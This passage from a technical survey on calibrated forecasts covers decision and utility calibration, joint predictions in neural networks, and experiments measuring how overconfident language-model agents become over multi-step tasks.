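Zhao and colleagues' algorithm repairs a predictor by finding the division with the largest sum, adding the average error in each region to every list in that region, and repeating until no division's sum exceeds the tolerance. In the two-clinic example, the three forecasts below Gustav's cutoff average 16.7%, but 20% of those patients have cancer, so each forecast rises by 3.3 points. The 50% forecast falls to 40%. Gustav's expected and actual losses now agree at 2.375, but Fiona's no longer agree, since she expects to lose 1.67 and loses 1.5. A correction at her cutoff changes the forecasts to 5%, 15%, 36.7% and 43.3%. Fiona's expected and actual losses are then both 1.5. Gustav now orders biopsies for both upper groups, and his expected and actual losses are both 2.25, less than before.

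The repetition must end because, whenever the sum exceeds $\varepsilon$, the corrections lower the average squared error by more than $\varepsilon^2$, by Jensen's inequality. This error is at most 2 at the start and can't fall below zero, so there are fewer than $2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Zhao and colleagues prove a looser limit, proportional to $K/\varepsilon^2$, which also holds for the version they run in practice. That version replaces the sharp regions with gradual ones so that they can search for the worst division by gradient descent.

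The theorem bounds the amount of data needed but not the computing time. Hegazy and colleagues cite a proof that measuring decision calibration takes time exponential in the number of outcomes, even with only two actions, so gradient descent may miss the worst division. In a test on images of skin lesions with seven diagnoses, a hospital that trusted the network's original probabilities generally lost much more than it expected. After recalibration, its expected and actual losses almost matched. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method helped less and was more prone to overfitting.

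### Forecasts that are only partly calibrated

Gustav may have no way to recalibrate the predictor. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, ask how someone in his position should act if he knows only that the forecasts pass certain tests. Let $f(X)$ be the forecast. Each test is a function $h$, and the forecasts pass it if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\big]=0.$$

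If $h$ is 1 for forecasts above 20% and 0 for the rest, passing the test means that the forecasts above 20% are right on average. The more tests the forecasts pass, the fewer possibilities remain for the true frequencies. A cautious person picks the policy whose lowest utility across those possibilities is highest.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that trusting the forecasts is the best cautious policy if they are right on average within each region where the person would take a given action. This is a slightly stronger form of decision calibration, and the predictor in the table has it for Fiona. One possibility consistent with this condition is that every forecast is exactly right, in which case no policy beats trusting them. Trusting them yields the same average utility in every other consistent possibility, because within each region the action is fixed, the utility is linear in the outcome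 and the average forecast is correct. So no other policy can guarantee a higher average utility. The argument still holds if the forecasts pass further tests, since exactly right forecasts pass every test.

This guarantee is weaker than the one from full calibration, which ensures that no other way of using the forecasts would actually do better. Fiona's forecasts of 30% and 50% would pass her two tests even if the true frequencies were 10% and 70%. She would then order biopsies, at a loss of 2 each, for the group forecast at 30%, where doing nothing would lose 1 on average. She can't know this from the tests, and skipping those biopsies would do worse if the forecasts were right.

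For Gustav, the same predictor passes only the tests at 20%, and trusting it is no longer the cautious choice. When forecasts are right on average within bins, the best cautious policy is to replace each forecast with the mean of its bin and act on that. Gustav's bins have means of 10% and 40%, so he orders biopsies for both upper groups and loses 2.25 per patient, whatever the frequencies inside the bins. If he trusted the forecasts, he could lose up to 3.375 per patient, which would happen if 80% of the patients with a 30% forecast had cancer and none with a 50% forecast did.

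With other tests, the person acts on an adjusted forecast. Let $\mathrm{val}(p)$ be the highest expected utility available when the true frequency is $p$. For a forecast $v$, the adjusted value $q^*(v)$ is the $p$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{val}(p)+p\cdot s(v),$$

where $s(v)$ is a weighted sum of the test functions at $v$. The weights come from an optimisation that standard software can solve. Without the second term, the minimum would be the least favourable frequency of all. The second term keeps the adjusted forecast consistent with the tests.

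Some tests are passed for free. If a neural network ends in a linear layer and its training on squared error has converged, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts, so $h(v)=v$ is such a test. Kiyani and colleagues used it on two datasets, where the decision maker chose a level of staffing for a bicycle-hire service or a level of investment in housing:

| | Bicycles, trusting | Bicycles, cautious | Housing, trusting | Housing, cautious |
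|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The cautious policy lost about 0.01 in ordinary conditions and gained 0.01 to 0.02 in the worst case. Kiyani and colleagues constructed the worst cases, so the table doesn't show how often such conditions arise. The theorems also require a finite number of actions and a utility linear in the forecast quantity.

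### Utility calibration

Fiona's total budget is right, but her expected losses for the two groups of patients are wrong. She expects to lose 0.5 on each patient with a 5% forecast and 1.5 on each with a 15% forecast, but loses 1 per patient on average in both groups. Decision calibration allows these errors because she takes the same action for both groups. They would matter if she wanted to transfer some patients to another clinic at the expected cost of their care.

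Utility calibration, Hegazy and colleagues' test of whether derived utilities are calibrated, detects the error. Fiona's valuations score 0.125, which comes from a gap of 0.5 on a quarter of her patients. A score of zero would make her valuations reliable, but not her decisions good. Hegazy and colleagues deliberately aimed for reliable valuations so that users can recognise when their prospects are poor.

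For a single known utility, the measure can be estimated from $n$ cases with an error of roughly $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of how many outcomes are possible, and computing it takes little longer than sorting the cases. Hegazy and colleagues also prove two bounds in terms of the score $U$, for utilities between −1 and 1. First, someone who accepts a case whenever its predicted utility exceeds a cutoff can gain at most $2U$ by adjusting the predictions in any way that preserves their order. Second, the predicted utilities differ on average by at most $\sqrt{8U}+U$ from some perfectly calibrated set of predictions. The second bound is loose, since a score of 0.01 guarantees only an average difference below 0.3.

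A predictor with many users needs a small score for every utility in a class. Finding the utility with the worst score in a rich class can be computationally infeasible, even if each utility assigns a fixed payoff to each outcome. But a sample whose size grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes is enough to estimate the score accurately for every utility in this fixed-payoff class, so any user can name her utility and have its score checked.

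Hegazy and colleagues instead draw utilities at random and plot the distribution of scores. For an image classifier with 1,000 categories, they drew 1,500 utilities from each of two classes. One class attached payoffs to the outcomes, and the other attached them to the rank the classifier gave the true category. The original classifier did worst on both. Among the recalibration methods, vector scaling, which rescales each category's score separately, did best on the rank-based utilities and worst on the outcome-based ones. Good results for one kind of user therefore did not imply good results for another.

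### Making a product linear

The proofs so far rely on a utility that is linear in whatever the forecaster predicts. If she predicts only the chance that each part works, the utility of a complete set is not linear in her predictions. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, build on an idea from earlier work: choose extra statistics $s_1(y),\dots,s_n(y)$ of the outcome so that the utility becomes

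$$u(a,y)=r_0(a)+r_1(a)\,s_1(y)+\dots+r_n(a)\,s_n(y),$$

and then forecast the average of each statistic as well.

In the example of the storm that brings either no rain or 40 mm, suppose a planner sets a water level $b$ and loses $(b-y)^2$ if the rainfall is $y$. The loss equals $b^2-2by+y^2$, which is linear in the two statistics $y$ and $y^2$. Their averages are 20 and 800, so the expected loss is $b^2-40b+800$. This is smallest at $b=20$, where it equals 400. A planner who puts the mean rainfall into the original formula also chooses 20, but calculates an expected loss of 0. The same two forecasts, of $y$ and $y^2$, give the expected loss for any $b$.

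For two yes-or-no outcomes, every utility has the form

$$u(y_1,y_2)=u_{00}+(u_{10}-u_{00})\,y_1+(u_{01}-u_{00})\,y_2+(u_{11}-u_{10}-u_{01}+u_{00})\,y_1y_2,$$

where $u_{10}$ is the utility if only the first event happens, and so on. The marginal predictions supply the averages of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The only other statistic is $y_1y_2$, whose average is the probability that both events happen. Its coefficient is zero for a person who loses 3 on each wet day of a weekend, so she doesn't need it. For someone who loses only if both days are wet, it is the only coefficient that isn't zero.

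A forecaster can avoid the product rule by forecasting the chance of joint success directly. In the example where one coin decides both steps of a task, she forecasts a 50% chance that both succeed and multiplies it by the payoff of 100 to get an expected value of 50. For the customer who needs 20 working parts, one forecast is enough, the chance that all 20 work, and the guarantee for a single yes-or-no event applies to it. For a customer who needs at least 18 working parts, the one forecast is the chance that at least 18 work.

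The number of statistics grows when the user chooses among many sets. In the example with four films, a service that recommends two of them needs the chance of at least one success for each of the six pairs. For larger choices, the number of joint forecasts is the number of possible sets:

| Size of the set | Sets from 20 items | Sets from 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 190 | 4,950 |
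| 3 | 1,140 | 161,700 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 75 million |
| 10 | 184,756 | 17 trillion |

If the utility can be any function of $d$ yes-or-no outcomes, it requires $2^d-1$ statistics, one for each non-empty set of outcomes. A full joint prediction contains all of them.

Lu and colleagues count the statistics needed for more general quantities between 0 and 1. If the utility is the $\beta$-th power of a weighted sum of $d$ quantities, then $d^\beta$ products of those quantities are enough. If a forecaster knows only that the utility changes at a rate of at most $L$, she can divide the range of each quantity into $L/\delta$ steps, where $\delta$ is the error she tolerates, and forecast the chance of each combination of steps. This takes $(L/\delta)^d$ statistics. With $L=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is 100 for two quantities and ten billion for ten.

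Economists often use the Cobb–Douglas utility function, which is a product, $y_1^{\alpha_1}\cdots y_d^{\alpha_d}$. Lu and colleagues write it as the exponential of a sum of logarithms and approximate the exponential by a polynomial, which takes on the order of $(1/\delta)^{\ln d}$ statistics. Their proof assumes that the sum of logarithms stays within fixed limits, so it doesn't cover quantities that can be zero, such as the outcome of a step that fails.

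Their main theorem concerns forecasts that a person uses over $T$ rounds, with no assumption about how the outcomes arise. It limits her regret, the average amount she could have saved by following another policy from a given collection, even if she could pick a different one for each action she took. With $n$ statistics, $m$ possible actions and coefficients whose sizes add up to at most $\lambda$, the regret is at most on the order of

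$$\lambda\, m\,\sqrt{\frac{n\,m}{T}}+2\delta,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For utilities of degree $\beta$, both $n$ and $\lambda$ grow like $d^\beta$, so the number of rounds needed for a given regret grows like $d^{3\beta}$. For $\beta=2$, going from 10 quantities to 20 multiplies it by 64, and for $\beta=3$ by 512. These are requirements of the proof, and a good model may learn faster. But Kiyani and colleagues, who mention the method as a way to extend their own results, also warn that the number of statistics is not always small enough to be practical.

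### The payoff that miscalibration costs

Real forecasts satisfy these conditions only approximately, so users need to know how much the remaining errors can reduce their payoffs. Gopalan and Hu describe a measure of this from Hu and Wu (2024), called the calibration decision loss. It compares two people who see only the forecasts and face the same decision problem, with payoffs between 0 and 1. One takes the forecasts at face value, and the other knows the best action for each forecast. The calibration decision loss is the largest difference between their average payoffs in any such problem.

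Carla, the forecaster who says 20% on 60 days and 50% on 40 days, has a calibration decision loss of 0.10. The worst decision problem for her listeners is a choice between a bet that pays 1 if it rains and a bet that pays 1 if it stays dry. At 50% the two bets look equally good, so a tiny bonus for betting on rain is enough to make a listener choose it. It rains on only 37.5% of those days, so he wins 37.5% of these bets instead of 62.5%. That lowers his average payoff by 0.25 on 40% of the days. On the other days he bets on dry weather, which is the better bet.

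For yes-or-no events, the calibration decision loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error, so Carla's error of 0.08 implies a loss between 0.0064 and 0.16. Gopalan and Hu show that both ends of the range can occur. If a forecaster always says 50% and the event happens 60% of the time, her error is 0.1, and a user can lose 0.2. If instead her forecasts are spread evenly from 10% to 100% and each is 10 points too high, her error is also 0.1, but a user loses at most about 0.01. A user who acts on any single cutoff then chooses wrongly only when the forecast is just above it, and loses little from each mistake.

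Gopalan and colleagues explain that no finite sample is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss in general. Suppose a predictor's outputs all lie between 0.49 and 0.51 and never repeat. If the events are coin flips, a user who trusts the forecasts loses almost nothing by doing so. But if each outcome follows from the later digits of the forecast by some erratic rule, a person who knew the rule would win every bet. Records in which no forecast appears twice can look the same in both situations. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the problem remains even when the trusting user is compared only with people who adjust the forecasts smoothly, because near a cutoff even a tiny smooth adjustment can reverse a decision.

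The problem becomes tractable if the adjustments must preserve the order of the forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the required sample size then grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired accuracy. They also allow adjustments that change the order, as long as the forecasts adjusted to values above any given cutoff form at most $r$ separate intervals. The required sample size then grows in proportion to $r$.

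A method from 1955 finds an order-preserving adjustment that suits every user at once. It sorts the cases by forecast, replaces each forecast with the observed frequency of the event, and merges neighbours whenever a lower forecast has a higher frequency. If forecasts of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% are equally common and the event happens 10%, 40%, 30% and 60% of the time, the method returns 10%, 35%, 35% and 60%. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the result is at least as good as any other order-preserving adjustment, up to a small error, in every decision problem with bounded payoffs. A forecaster can therefore give this guarantee to all users without knowing what they will decide, but the guarantee doesn't protect them against competitors who know of a pattern that isn't reflected in the order of the forecasts.

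### Information that the forecaster lacks

These guarantees apply only to people who act on the forecast alone. The barometer example showed that the utility a person expects can be wrong if he also uses other information. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that his decisions can also suffer, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

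In their model, a doctor forms her own confidence that a treatment will help a patient and then sees a computer's calibrated probability. They argue that a rational doctor follows a monotone rule: if she would treat a patient, she would also treat one for whom both her confidence and the computer's were at least as high, other things being equal. They show that there are infinitely many situations in which every monotone rule is worse than the best rule. Suppose Hanna, a doctor, sees 100 patients and wants to treat exactly those who would benefit:

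| Hanna's confidence | Computer's probability | Patients | Patients who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 40% | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| high | 40% | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| low | 60% | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| high | 60% | 40 | 28 (70%) |

The computer is calibrated, since 16 of the 40 patients it gives a 40% probability would benefit, as would 36 of the 60 it gives a 60% probability. Hanna's judgement is informative too, because 53% of the patients she is confident about would benefit, against 50% of the others. The best rule treats the patients in the first and last rows and is right for 68 of the 100. But a monotone rule that treats the first row has to treat everybody. The best monotone rule treats only the last row and is right for 64. Following the computer alone is right for 60.

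The argument depends on Hanna's rule being monotone. With good records of all four groups, she could learn the best rule from the table, however odd it looked. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that she is unlikely to find it, because it means treating patients when both she and the computer are doubtful. They offer this as an explanation for experiments in which people struggled to tell from calibrated probabilities when to trust a prediction. A better computer model might not solve the problem. The theorem holds even if the computer's probability is exactly right given all the data it has about the patient, because Hanna may know something else.

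Their remedy is to calibrate the computer's probability separately within each level of the doctor's confidence. This is a case of multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. For Hanna, the computer would report 60% and 40% for the two groups of patients about whom she has low confidence, and 20% and 70% for the other two. Treating every patient above 50% is then a monotone rule that is right for 68 patients. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the calibration within each level is accurate to $\alpha/2$ by their definition, some monotone rule comes within $2.5\alpha$ of the best average utility.

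The doctor has to record her confidence before she sees the computer's probability, and the computer has to use it as an input. Calibration also needs enough patients at every combination of her confidence and the computer's probability. The algorithm that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez adapt divides the probabilities into bins of width $\alpha/4$. To come within 0.1 of the best utility, $\alpha$ must be 0.04, which means 100 bins for each level of her confidence, or 300 groups of patients if she distinguishes three levels.

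## Experiments on neural networks and language-model agents

Calibrated predictions can provably mislead when someone combines them. Researchers have measured how often trained predictors have this fault and how much harm it does, which the proof alone doesn't show. They first tested neural networks on artificial data, where the experimenter knows the true probabilities, and have since tested language-model agents on tasks of up to 50 steps, where the true probabilities are unknown.

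### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares seven ways of making a neural network express uncertainty. Each problem begins with a random network, with two hidden layers of 50 units, that gives every point in the plane a probability of belonging to class 1 rather than class 0. The experimenters draw between 1 and 1,000 points, assign each a class at random using its probability, and train the method under test on these examples. The method then predicts the classes of new points, one or ten at a time.

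The experimenters have the random network, so they know the true probability of every combination of classes. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these true probabilities and the method's predictions. Even an ideal method has a positive loss, because a finite set of examples never completely determines the random network.

The simplest method trains one network. An ensemble trains several from different starting points and averages their predictions. Dropout switches off random units and averages over many passes. Bayes by backprop learns a probability distribution for every weight, a hypermodel generates many different networks from random inputs, and Langevin sampling moves randomly among sets of weights that fit the data. In an ensemble with prior functions, each member's output includes the output of a random network that stays fixed during training.

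| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss, one prediction | Loss, ten predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
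| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The seven methods look nearly equal on accuracy, calibration and single predictions, but their losses on ten predictions differ clearly. The ensemble with prior functions has the second-best loss on ten predictions despite having the worst calibration error.

The single network treats the classes of the ten points as independent, so its loss on ten predictions should be about ten times its loss on one, or 1.29. The measured loss of 1.367 is close to that. A method can do better only if it accounts for what the points have in common. The classes are independent given the random network, but a forecaster who doesn't know the network can learn about one point's class from another's. If one point turns out to be in class 1, its neighbours probably are too.

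The two ensembles differ only in the prior functions, which are fixed random networks, so comparing them shows where this knowledge can come from. Networks trained on the same few examples tend to agree even far from the data, and adding the fixed networks keeps their predictions different there. This greatly improved joint predictions when examples were scarce, and it helped more as the number of outcomes predicted together grew. Wang-Henderson and colleagues used prior functions in their search for drug molecules. Their training objective scores only single predictions, so they first trained the fixed networks to imitate realistic random functions, which consistently gave good joint predictions.

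Wen and colleagues' upper bound on the utility lost by acting on an imperfect joint prediction is too loose to show whether such differences matter. The single network's prediction loss is 0.42 higher than that of Langevin sampling, which makes the bound at least about 0.92, and no decision can lose more than 1 in utility.

### Learning which option pays

Osband and colleagues therefore measured decisions directly. Each method had 1,000 options to choose from, each described by 50 numbers, and a new random network set each option's chance of giving a reward. In every round, the method chose one option and received only that option's result. All methods used Thompson sampling, which draws one network from the method's current distribution over possible networks and chooses the option with the highest predicted chance of reward under that network. They left out Langevin sampling because it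 was several orders of magnitude too slow for this test.

After 50,000 rounds, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option correlated strongly with the loss on ten predictions, but not significantly with the loss on single predictions.

This agrees with Wen and colleagues' example of an option that is equally likely to pay always or never. Suppose a player has ten rounds and can choose in each between this option and one that pays half the time. If she treats every result as an independent 50% chance, she expects 5 wins whatever she does. With the right joint prediction, she tries the uncertain option first and expects 7.25 wins, because she wins all ten rounds if it pays and an average of 4.5 by switching to the other option if it doesn't.

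With 1,000 options, the same effect arises from similarity between options, because a method learns more from a failure if it also lowers its estimates for similar options. The single network can sample only one model of the world, so it keeps choosing the option that currently looks best.

The six methods in this test had nearly the same loss on single predictions, from 0.128 to 0.130 on the testbed, so the lack of correlation between that loss and the results doesn't show that bad single predictions would be harmless. The methods also differed in more than their joint predictions, although they shared a decision rule.

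Another concern is that the random networks had the same form as the networks under test. Osband and colleagues repeated the experiments with seven activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit) and layers of 5 to 100 units. The methods' rankings by joint loss and by success in the decision task hardly changed. Their rankings by single-prediction loss sometimes reversed, as one would expect if the differences were mostly noise.

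### Test cases that have something in common

A joint test is informative only if its cases are related, as the bag of coins in Osband and colleagues' 2022 follow-up showed. Random cases are mostly unrelated when the inputs have many dimensions. In a simple classification problem with five or more inputs, an ideal forecaster and one who always predicted 50% differed less than twofold in loss, even when 10,000 random test cases were predicted together.

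Their remedy is to draw two cases at random and build a ten-case test by sampling repeatedly from those two. Repeating a single case would not be enough, because a forecaster who wrongly believed that all the coins in the bag shared one unknown bias would still predict repeated tosses of one coin perfectly. Her mistake would show only when a second coin was tossed. With 100-dimensional inputs, tests of ten random cases no longer distinguished the methods, but tests built from pairs did, and they ranked the methods in the same order as with two-dimensional inputs.

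The follow-up also included ten real datasets, ranging from 120 measured flowers to 240,000 handwritten digits. After tuning, the seven methods did not differ significantly on single predictions but differed greatly on joint ones. The joint losses on real and artificial data had a correlation of 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99).

The pair test is somewhat artificial on real data. Each test picture has one recorded label, so a picture that appears five times has the same label every time. Part of the score therefore rewards a forecaster for expecting copies of a picture to share a label. Few decisions depend on this, but many depend on how different cases are related.

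### Changing only the dependence

An experiment best isolates the effect of dependence between outcomes when all the forecasts it compares have the same marginal predictions. In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) scored neural networks and related models on batches of numerical outcomes and found that the joint score depended almost entirely on the quality of the marginal predictions. They therefore gave every method the same means and variances, taken from a reference model, so that the methods differed only in the correlations they predicted. They also formed the batches from strongly correlated points, since points drawn at random are usually almost uncorrelated.

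One experiment used artificial data with known true correlations to test whether accurate correlation estimates are useful. Each method chose which extra points to measure in order to improve predictions at certain known locations. A measurement helps if its value is correlated with the values at those locations. One fixed model made all the final predictions, so the methods could differ only in the points they chose. The accuracy of a method's correlation estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the quality of the final predictions. When the methods instead chose the points whose individual values they were least certain about, the quality of the final predictions was unrelated to the accuracy of their variance estimates.

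On eight real datasets, Wang and colleagues ranked seven methods from 0 (best) to 6 (worst) by their correlations. A slow sampling method had an average rank of 1.8 and an ensemble 1.9. Dropout came last at 4.7, although it was among the best on one dataset and did well on single predictions. The ensemble's success conflicts with results from the Neural Testbed, where an ensemble was no better than a single network. The first study used numerical predictions and the second used classification, and neither result justifies a general ranking of methods.

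*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) compares two forecasts of people's behaviour in economic choices that have the same marginal predictions. Both add random errors to the same predicted averages, but one draws a whole set of errors together, while the other draws each error separately, which destroys the dependence between them. Drawing the errors together lowered the energy score, which measures the overall distance between forecast and outcome, by 2% (from 0.316 to 0.309). It lowered the variogram score, which is based on differences between pairs of quantities, by 31% (from 0.090 to 0.061). An evaluator who used only the energy score could conclude that dependence hardly matters.

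Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, show that the harm from ignoring dependence also varies with the quantity being calculated. Their network forecasts temperature, humidity, wind speed and two air pressure measures at 96 South Korean weather stations, from 1 to 48 hours ahead. They then removed the correlations it had learned while keeping the forecast of each variable unchanged.

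In Yi and Seo's test, removing the correlations had the largest effect on the forecast of the difference between the two pressures, which rise and fall together. It widened that forecast 9-fold at 1 hour and 32-fold at 48 hours. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If each pressure has a standard deviation of 2 units and their correlation is 0.99, the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4+4-7.92}\approx0.28$. A forecaster who assumes independence drops the covariance term and gets 2.8, which is ten times too wide.

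Replacing the learned correlations changed the Brier score by less than 5% for forecasts of a rare combination of heat and dryness, which occurs about 0.5% of the time. From 6 hours ahead onwards, these forecasts were slightly better without them, although correlations learned by the same network were essential for another derived quantity.

A joint forecast can also fail for technical reasons. The network has a lower limit on some of its uncertainty estimates to keep the calculation stable. In a version that represented the two pressures in the ordinary way, this limit made the predicted variance of their difference 10.5 times the actual variance at 1 hour. Representing the second pressure by its difference from the first reduced this ratio to 1.0–1.3 at all lead times.

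### Scoring an agent during its run

For an agent, the outcomes to combine are the steps of a single run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports tests of four language models on two kinds of task. In HotpotQA, the agent answers questions that require facts from several articles, in up to six steps. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 300 questions. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores in a simulated home, in up to 50 steps. The small open models Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B completed 512 and 416 runs, respectively.

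At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and the chance that the whole task would succeed. The paper's metric is the expected calibration error of the stated chances of success, calculated over all steps in ten bins. Calculating it requires only knowing whether each run succeeded, so nobody has to judge individual steps.

The paper compares these forecasts with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. It also tests the running product of the agent's step confidences. Ranking quality is the chance that a checkpoint from a successful run gets a higher forecast than one from a failed run, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

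| Task and model | Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | stated chance of success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.59 |
| | product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.63 |
| | step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | stated chance of success | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.53 |
| | product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.73 |
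| | step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | stated chance of success | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.29 |
| | product of step confidences | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.66 |
| | step number only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.77 |

On the household tasks, the step number did better than the agents' stated chances on all three measures, and each difference remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The step number is informative there because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue to the limit. Runs of the easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs of the hardest type took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

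On HotpotQA, the comparison between the stated chances and the step number was inconclusive after the same correction. Gemini's runs were short and similar in length, averaging 2.7 steps, so the step number ranked them no better than guessing. Gemini's own forecasts ranked them significantly better. It also answered more questions correctly than the weaker Qwen model (72% against 66%), but its calibration error was 0.248, about twice as high.

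Llama's ranking quality was 0.29, meaning it tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed. Its stated chance of success was about 60% in the first ten steps and above 80% in the last ten, when most of the runs still going were about to fail. Recalibration lowered the calibration error to almost zero by replacing every forecast with nearly the same number. The Brier score became 0.098, the same as always forecasting the average rate of 11%. Like Ada's forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day, the recalibrated forecasts were calibrated but did not distinguish between cases.

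The baseline must not use information from the future. When the paper added the total length of the run to the HotpotQA baseline, its ranking quality rose from 0.56 to 0.65. But the total length isn't known during a run, and here it partly reveals the result. Runs that took three steps succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 13% for those that reached the sixth step.

### Overconfidence near the end

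Putting all the checkpoints into one score can hide errors that change sign during a run. These are the HotpotQA forecasts of Qwen2.5-32B, with gaps in percentage points:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Average stated chance | Share that succeeded | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 |
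| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 |

The agent was too pessimistic at the start and too optimistic from step 3 on. Recalibrating all the checkpoints together lowered the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028. But the gaps at steps 4 to 6 either barely changed or grew, because those steps have only 99 of the 954 checkpoints and so had little influence on the recalibration.

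Someone might want to stop a failing run at steps 4 to 6. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 and letting the agent finish costs 40. The average stated chance of success at these steps is 58%, so a user who trusts it expects to gain 18 by continuing. But only 29% of these checkpoints belong to successful runs, so she loses 11 on average.

The calibration error of the worst step is an unreliable safeguard when some steps have few runs. The paper calculated it only for steps with at least 30 runs, which excluded steps 5 and 6, where the gaps were largest. The worst remaining step had 2.3 times the overall error, but a simulated forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step typically reached 2.2 times because small samples give noisy estimates. The signed gaps show the trend more clearly. The gap was 38 points higher at late steps than at early steps, and this difference was positive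 in all 5,000 random resamplings of the runs.

All four models became more overconfident as their runs went on:

| Task and model | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −10 | +29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25 | +61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −12 | +42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +30 | +83 |

Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. The long runs all come from small open models, so they don't show how a frontier model would behave after 40 steps. The paper also did not test estimators trained on many features of a run, such as the one in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026).

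### How much the steps depend on each other

Testing the product rule itself requires a record of which steps succeeded. To get one, the paper's experiment gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions, where a chain succeeds only if all four answers are right. The questions were either school mathematics problems or trivia, and the model answered each chain either in one conversation or in four separate ones. Each of the four conditions had 150 chains.

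| Questions | Conversation | Average accuracy | Accuracy to the fourth power | Chains that succeeded | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | shared | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | separate | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Trivia | shared | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Trivia | separate | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Errors had a clearly positive correlation only for the mathematics problems in a shared conversation, where the interval for the correlation ran from 0.02 to 0.16. With four tests and no correction for multiple comparisons, one such result could be chance. In the other three conditions, multiplying the accuracies gave almost exactly the observed joint accuracy. The design removes nearly every source of dependence, because no question needs the answer to an earlier one. The experiment therefore shows that the product rule works when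 errors are independent, but it doesn't show that agents' steps are independent.

The product of the model's stated confidences was still far too high. The model's average confidence in its answers was between 0.90 and 0.98, and the products averaged 0.65 to 0.91 across the conditions, but only 29% to 42% of the chains succeeded. In the shared mathematics condition, the stated product averaged 0.84, the product of the true accuracies was 0.37, and the success rate was 0.42. Overconfidence in the steps therefore added 0.47 to the estimate, and ignoring dependence subtracted 0.05. A simple regression on summary figures such as the average and lowest confidence in a chain, with no model of dependence, reduced the calibration error from 0.36–0.53 to 0.04–0.18.

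In the household tasks, the steps are dependent again because each action changes the situation for the next. ALFWorld includes a planner that finds the shortest route to the goal from any position, and a step counts as successful if it does not lengthen that route. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the average success rates of the first 20 steps is 0.49, but the actual rate of error-free runs over those steps was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures are 0.14 and 0.27. The product rule therefore understates the chance of an error-free run, as expected with positive dependence. The paper's bound on the product rule's error was 0.23 at step 20, not far above the actual 0.13, but 0.76 at step 50.

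Part of this dependence arises because some chores are harder than others, a shared uncertainty like the inspector's about a batch. The experimenters ran each game about four times, so they could also measure the dependence between steps within the same game. The correlation between a step's success and an error-free record up to that point was 0.08 across all runs and 0.04 within games. Estimating the chance of success on a randomly chosen chore requires accounting for both sources of dependence, but only the within-game figure is relevant to whether one mistake causes another.

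That figure depends heavily on what counts as a successful step:

| A step succeeds if | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| it does not lengthen the route to the goal | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| the game permits the action | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| it shortens the route | 0.40 | 0.27 |

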